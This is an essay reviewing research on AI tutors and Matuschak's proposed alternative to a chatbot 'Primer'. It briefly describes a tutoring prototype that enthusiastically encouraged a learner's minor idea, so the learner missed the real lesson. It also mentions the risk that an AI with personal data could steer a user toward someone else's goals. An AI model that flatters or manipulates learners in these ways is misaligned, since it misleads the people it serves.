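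*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential experiment with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a large high school in Turkey. Some practised with a plain chatbot running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. The plain chatbot improved students' results on the practice problems by 48%, and the hint version improved them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Students who had used the hint version only matched the control group, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

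The hints therefore prevented the harm but produced no gain on the test, even though students did extremely well in practice. Success at solving problems had again failed to bring a matching gain in learning, but for a different reason than in Matuschak's argument. He describes a learner who is too overloaded to have any attention left for learning, while these students could leave the hard part to the AI.

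Plain chatbots do not always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the computer labs allowed AI, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, already open on each machine. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They also rated the work 11% more enjoyable.

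The task may explain why this result differs from the Turkish one. In mathematics practice, students are learning to work out solutions, so a chatbot that supplies them removes the practice. A student who asks for an explanation of gene editing still has to understand the answer. This fits how students used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked it to explain things kept their advantage a week later, while those who had it draft their essays handed in better work on the day but lost that advantage when they wrote unaided. However, the students chose how to use it, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the students.

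### Tutors that hold back

Designers of AI tutors usually try to make them withhold answers. The physicist Greg Kestin's tutor at Harvard had instructions to encourage students to think and try for themselves first. KQED reported that students using it did the same activities as in his classes, and that he supplied it with the feedback he planned to give in person. The comparison group was taught through "active learning", in which students struggle with problems together before the instructor explains. Kestin and his colleagues reported that the AI group learned more, and the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported a large rise in engagement. The researchers thought the tutor was best for introducing new material, which would free class time for projects and group work. Contractor and Reyes point out that students in this trial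 could decide how long to spend, so the result reflects time spent as well as teaching.

Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi tested a stricter approach. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), they describe a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. A pupil who got a question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a model derived from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A person checked each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent. LearnLM had instructions to help pupils find their own mistakes through Socratic questions, without revealing the answer.

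Pupils corrected their mistakes far more often when they chatted with LearnLM or a human tutor than when they got a written hint. On the first question of the next unit, on a new topic, 66.2% of answers were right after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The question also came soon after the tutoring, so it is a limited test of whether the knowledge lasts. Only 27 pupils answered the survey about their experience.

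The tutors' corrections may be more informative than the scores. They sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged or nearly so. Their most common reason for editing the rest, in 44% of edits, was to change the pace before a pupil lost patience. One tutor described LearnLM pressing a child to explain a correct answer when the child only wanted to move on. The tutors had to judge when a pupil had struggled long enough, which the Primer seems to do for Nell. Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger follow-up with 1,525 pupils in ten schools.

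AI tutors now compare well with human tutors when the learners are adults and the goal is narrow. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 participants took practice sections of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, before and after tutoring. The AI tutors as a group produced gains statistically equivalent to those of human tutors. But these tests don't measure how much people remember later or whether they want to continue.

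### Getting students to use the help

LearnLM's developers also ran a much larger trial in Sierra Leone with Fab AI, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with 3.0 Pro. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes' scores, enough to move a student in the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Teachers introduced each lesson, put students in pairs to work with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up, so the trial measures the effect of the whole arrangement, not the chatbot alone. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained most, so the lessons tended to widen gaps in achievement. The developers suspect that motivation, reading and digital literacy are the main barriers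 for students who start behind. Use was high, averaging about 15 hours, but teachers had scheduled it, and the evidence of enthusiasm comes from what teachers said in focus groups.

When students had more choice, the results were worse. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report an autumn 2025 trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. They randomly gave some instructors a GPT-4o tutor that drew on the instructors' own course materials. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimate was 0.29 and less certain. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations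 or solutions, and fewer than one in a hundred were for feedback on their own work. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts this trial with another study by one of the researchers, which found tentative signs that a little AI-supported practice might help struggling middle schoolers.

The longest of these trials tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor from Khan Academy, where Matuschak once worked. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Khanmigo was set to coach them without giving answers. Students assigned to use it with Khan Academy's exercises gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as other studies have found for the exercises without AI. Almost all of them tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the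 sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reported that many students went off topic or tried to get it to give them the answer. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, told Chalkbeat that the study had highlighted "how much motivation matters".

More engagement might not solve the problem. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) cites a tutoring system, Ruffle&Riley, that held students' attention better than reading did but taught them no more in the short term. Asking for help with an assigned exercise also shows only limited initiative. Some of these trials recorded enjoyment, hours of use or messages sent, but none reports as a main result whether students went on to choose their own problems. Matuschak thinks the Primer would fail to develop the ability to do that.

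## What does Matuschak want instead of a chatbot tutor?

Matuschak ends the essay by proposing to reverse the Primer's approach. The Primer's makers began with learning goals and invented a story to teach them. Matuschak would begin with projects and interests that people already find meaningful, and add whatever teaching those turn out to require. People would get this help where they do the work, among real tools and colleagues, instead of in a fantasy world on a screen. The satisfaction of doing the work better would keep them engaged, rather than the entertainment the Primer relies on.

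Such a system would not be a "primer", a word Matuschak had come to dislike because it puts preparation before taking part. In a draft, he contrasted reading a book about start-ups, which only describes what founders do, with joining Y Combinator, where people are already doing it in a community of founders.

This draws on situated learning, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's theory that newcomers learn a practice by joining the people who do it, at first in small ways. But beginners often can't do enough to join in. Matuschak calls this a real design problem but thinks communities can usually overcome it. In the note *The Primer++ is embedded in a field, bootstrapping participation through enacted experience*, he suggests starting newcomers with "enacted experiences", situations an author designs so that newcomers learn from the consequences of their own actions. He admits these are hard to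 write and distribute. A better Primer built this way would be part of the field it introduced, and its users would share its makers' goals.

Matuschak is less sure what the system would look like. He doubts it would be a book, because it has to accompany people through their lives, and he compares it to air, the medium that carries sound. He expects some form of ubiquitous computing, which spreads computers through people's surroundings, but calls his sense of its shape "still quite hazy". The essay describes the system as general-purpose, which Hon objected to. An older stub, *The Primer++*, is closer to Hon's view because it imagines a family of environments that take different forms in different fields.

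### Sam's project

The essay refers readers to Matuschak's talk "How Might We Learn?" for a first sketch. The talk follows Sam, an imaginary software engineer who is bored at work and fascinated by brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a machine. Sam tries to read the research papers but meets too many unfamiliar topics at once. Matuschak imagines an AI that, with Sam's permission, knows Sam's old coursework, current work projects and browsing history, and uses them to look for a starting point that suits a programmer. One of the papers relies on unpublished software to analyse its data, so Sam decides to build an open-source version.

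While Sam writes code, the AI can see the editor, the paper and the documentation for the data, and can propose changes across applications. When Sam asks what a setting in the code means, the AI uses all three to explain it. The AI underlines the assumptions it has made, and clicking on one opens the relevant line of the documentation. For downsampling, which shrinks a recording by keeping fewer of its measurements, the AI makes an interactive figure from Sam's data. Sam tries different rates and sees some peaks vanish. Sam can open the figure's code and reuse it.

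Short answers are no longer enough when Sam reaches band-pass filters, which keep only a chosen range of frequencies. Sam could paste in code from the AI but wouldn't understand it. Matuschak considers chat a poor medium for long explanations, so the AI recommends a thousand-page undergraduate textbook and marks several routes through it. A 25-page route covers what the filters do and why. A longer one adds the mathematics, and the longest prepares Sam to build filters. Notes at the start of each section relate it to Sam's project, and the AI picks out the most useful exercises. Matuschak prefers this to having an AI write a separate book for every reader, because people in a field need shared texts.

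A widget on the home screen helps Sam remember by showing practice questions based on what Sam has highlighted and asked. Ordinary spaced repetition systems show the same question for years, but these questions vary each time, refer to Sam's project and get harder. Longer exercises open in the notebook where Sam is already writing code. The AI also suggests a local meetup, where Sam gets to know a scientist and arranges to have coffee. Sam records the conversation with permission, and the AI turns one surprising moment into another question to think about.

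This is a story about a design, not a tested system. Matuschak invented both the assistant and its user, Sam, so every suggestion suits Sam, and Sam never loses interest. The story shows what Matuschak would like to exist, but it isn't evidence that a real engineer would learn more this way or stay with the project.

### Two cheers for chatbot tutors

In the same talk, Matuschak gives chatbot tutors "two cheers". He says language models answer unusual questions very well if the learner can state them clearly. On routine tasks, they can often work out what has gone wrong and get the learner moving again. But he thinks people who design tutors for others, not for themselves, underrate what a human tutor does. The human tutor he has in mind is a postdoc or graduate student, whom he could hire surprisingly cheaply because universities pay them so badly.

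If Matuschak hired a tutor to learn signal processing, he would expect every session to relate to his interest in brain-computer interfaces. The chatbot tutors he saw people describing in 2024 had a list of things he ought to know, and would treat him as "defective until I say the right things". The technology never required this, since a general chatbot has no syllabus and anyone can tell it what they want to build.

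Following the learner's lead can cause the opposite problem. In July 2025 OpenAI released Study Mode, which makes ChatGPT guide students step by step. Modern Descartes' *What ChatGPT Study Mode gets right and wrong* (2025), a post by the founder of a tutoring start-up, describes using a similar prototype. The founder seized on a minor idea, and the AI encouraged it so enthusiastically that the founder missed the real lesson. A good human tutor serves the learner's purpose partly by pointing out when the learner has misunderstood what that purpose requires.

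The founder also thinks very few students learn for the sake of learning, and most want a diploma, a licence or a test score. Matuschak also distrusts learning for its own sake, but he has creative purposes in mind. A tutor that served its users' own purposes might often be an exam-preparation app.

A human tutor can also sit beside him while he works, see what he is pointing at and take over the keyboard for a minute. He described the chatbot tutors of 2024 as being in a "windowless box", with access only to what users gave them. Newer technology has since removed much of this limit. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could read a screen, move the cursor and type, and agents that work across files and applications are now ordinary products.

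In *Apps and programming*, a talk given at MIT in March 2026, Matuschak observed that people who can't program mostly used coding agents for small tools "at the periphery of their real work". Programs like Photoshop confine extensions to side panels, so an agent can't yet easily change the main screen where an expert works. In *What's beyond the browser*, Manfredi demonstrates Telepath, an experimental computer that comes closer to Sam's assistant. It draws on personal context and assembles its interface around what the user is trying to do.

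Matuschak's third contrast is that a human tutor gets to know him, while chatbot tutors were "transactional, amnesic". He predicted that engineers could fix the forgetting, and they largely have. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations. But he also wanted the tutor to be someone from the field he hoped to enter, so that talking to them was already a way of taking part in it, and memory doesn't provide that. The newsletter Edtech Insiders reports a similar caution from Stanford's SCALE initiative, which studies tutoring. Meta-analyses have found that tutoring has an average benefit of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the evidence is strongest for live teaching by people. SCALE concludes that we can't yet apply this evidence to AI tutors just because they respond to one pupil at a time.

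His last contrast is about character. People often cite Aristotle's tutoring of Alexander the Great, as Fortune (2026) did at the start of an article on AI schooling for rich families. Matuschak thinks the valuable part was watching an earnest, intellectually engaged adult at work, and seeing why he cared about a problem and what he found tasteful. An AI can describe a discipline's values and imitate someone who holds them, but we don't know whether a student would take on those values from it, and no product feature obviously settles that. The question doesn't arise for Sam, whose AI sends him to meet a scientist.

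By late 2026, AI tutors' poor memory and confinement to a chat window are mostly choices or gaps in particular products. Someone has always had to choose whose agenda a tutor serves, and in schools that person is rarely the learner. Fortune describes Alpha School, where AI tutors teach the core subjects and pupils spend their afternoons in workshops on life skills. Better software could bring the lessons into the workshops, but only if the school wanted to organise the day that way.

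### New attempts to build the Primer

In July 2026, Y Combinator, Matuschak's favourite example of the alternative, published an appeal headed "The Primer" for a patient AI tutor that would grow with a child, starting with reading, writing and arithmetic. It said that Stephenson's invention was beginning to feel possible. The appeal was probably one of Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, which are ideas it would like founders to pursue, not companies it has funded. The list for winter 2027 has no such item.

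One team replied that it was already building a Primer using Direct Instruction, a method that breaks a subject into small, explicit steps and has pupils practise each one until they master it. The team argued that children can't think broadly with knowledge they don't have. Evidence on novices partly supports this, but the plan still puts foundations first and the child's own purposes later, which is the order Matuschak objects to.

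An open-source project, also called The Primer, follows the novel more closely. The Primer's *Vision & pedagogy* promises one child, one companion and a conversation that lasts for years. If a child asks how far away the Moon is, the software gives the distance and then asks how long it would take to drive there. It brings old topics back at growing intervals, looks for signs of frustration and suggests breaks. It has no points, badges or streaks, so it avoids the gamification that Matuschak rejects. It communicates mainly by voice, which leaves the child's hands free. Ello, which makes a reading and mathematics tutor for children aged 4 to 9, has a more basic reason to avoid text. *Teaching a child in <1000 ms* (2026) points out that a small child can't read a chat window.

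The open-source developers write that the fictional Primer needed a hidden human actor, Miranda, and that language models can now supply the conversation. They treat her role as a technical limitation, but if Stephenson's advice on Reddit was right, they are removing the part that mattered most. They acknowledge that a child's interaction with parents is still the most powerful learning environment.

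Other projects called Primer have different aims. The Primer that Mollick and colleagues released in November 2026 helps teachers build classroom simulations. An AI interviews the teacher about the lesson and drafts a design. Once the teacher approves it, other AI agents build the simulation. A student then prepares with a mentor character, practises with another, and gets feedback from a third. In one format the student might pitch a company to a sceptical investor, and in the other the student explains an idea to someone who doesn't understand it. Neither the paper nor the software's web page, Wharton Generative AI Labs' *The Primer Project*, mentions Stephenson or his novel, so the name may just be the ordinary word for an introductory book. A school company called Primer says its model comes from early American textbooks.

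The Wharton software lets students practise doing something, as Matuschak would want, but the teacher sets the purpose. Mollick and colleagues do this on principle, because they think AI models don't reliably teach well on their own. When they tried the software with schoolteachers between February and June 2026, its characters sometimes helped students too quickly or drifted from the lesson's goal. They have not yet tested whether students learn from it.

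### Objections to the inverted design

Sam's assistant needs access to nearly everything Sam reads, writes and does on a computer. Matuschak assumes it runs on Sam's own machine and with Sam's consent, which would remove much of the risk, but not all of it. Sam's work projects presumably belong to an employer, and Sam can't consent on the employer's behalf.

Running the AI locally is more realistic than it was in 2024. Y Combinator says in one of its requests that open-weight models, which anyone can download, now compete with the best closed models on meaningful benchmarks. The open-source Primer's developers reported in June 2026 that it could generate about 9.4 tokens, or roughly seven words, a second on a phone's processor. But the largest open models need far more hardware than a laptop has, and talking to a child is easier than following everything on an engineer's screen.

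More seriously, a system that knows what Sam finds captivating could use the same record to steer Sam toward someone else's goals as easily as to help. The fictional Primer manipulates Nell with this kind of knowledge. Keeping the data on Sam's machine protects Sam only if Sam also controls the AI's goals. For a child, a parent or school would probably control those goals.

Many pupils also have no project for an AI to support. Sam has a degree, a technical job and an obsession, and the AI only has to connect them. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Gave 12-Year-Olds Access to an AI Tutor* that the Tennessee pupils largely ignored Khanmigo. An AI with access to their browsing histories might have found better topics for them, but it couldn't have assumed that they wanted to build anything. Matuschak's enacted experiences are meant for people who don't yet have a project, and he finds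 them the hardest part of his plan to produce.

The objection that has grown most since 2024 is that an agent might do Sam's project for him. Matuschak pictured Sam starting out with Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. By early 2026, Matuschak himself was using agents to create complex extensions for his note-taking program, Obsidian, without supervising the code. One of them turns comments he speaks while reading a printed book into notes linked to the right passages. He had repeatedly given up on such extensions because they took so much intricate work. He wanted a better way to read, so he lost little by letting agents do that work.

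An agent could plausibly build Sam's whole package too. This is awkward for Matuschak, because people in an enabling environment learn as a by-product of doing something else, and they don't learn if an agent does it for them. Nothing in Sam's story prevents this, since the AI offers code and Sam decides how much of it to understand.

The best reply is that Sam wants to join a field, which takes more than a finished package. Sam would need to follow the scientist's conversation and judge whether a filter has removed a real signal. The design therefore works for people who want to understand, or whose project will fail if they don't. As agents improve, fewer people will be in the second group. Matuschak's system can, by design, only offer understanding, whereas a tutor with a syllabus can require some of it.

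His own team's experience suggests that having a purpose may not be enough protection. He spent 2025 working with two designers who could program only a little. At the start of the year, the coding models' work fell apart after a couple of revisions, but by the end the designers were developing new interfaces with them for weeks at a time. One of the designers, Nio Ono, described feeling "free to act" but also "robbed of agency" and hardly able to recognise any personal goals. Matuschak found his attention fragmented, and said all three had caught themselves exchanging messages with agents to avoid thinking carefully about a problem. These are only three people's impressions, but all three are skilled adults with projects they love, the people his design should suit best.

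### Matuschak's worries about AI

In the 2024 talk, Matuschak said he was "tremendously worried" about the social effects of AI. He mentioned despots locking in their power, easier access to bioweapons, and economic chaos. He would not feel ethically comfortable researching more powerful frontier models (the most capable AI systems).

Matuschak's main moral concern about AI in education was that it would entrench a condescending idea of learning, in which software identifies exactly what children don't know and fills them with what is good for them. He preferred the old description of the computer as a "bicycle for the mind", because a bicycle goes wherever its rider wants. Even that seemed incomplete to him, since people doing creative work are often trying to reach places nobody has mapped.

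*Apps and programming* doesn't change this position. The talk is about who gets to invent software, and Matuschak doesn't mention tutors or say whether he would now work on frontier models. He does rely on such models more than before, and says coding agents let him build perhaps ten times as fast. Using models other people have built is consistent with declining to build stronger ones, but his research now benefits from progress he was unwilling to advance himself. He expects the agents' technical shortcomings to fade soon if the past year's trend continues, and worries more about how working with them affects people's attention and thinking.

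Matuschak still dislikes chat, and complains that the industry has taken an astounding new kind of intelligence and "crammed all that power into chat interfaces" that have barely changed since he was a teenager. At MIT he showed a prototype reading program whose extensions work together on the same page, even when their developers know nothing of one another. One extension colours sentences by their role in a paper's argument, another marks the citations the reader has already followed up, and a third holds notes in the margin. Sam's AI would need a program like this to add personal notes to a shared textbook.
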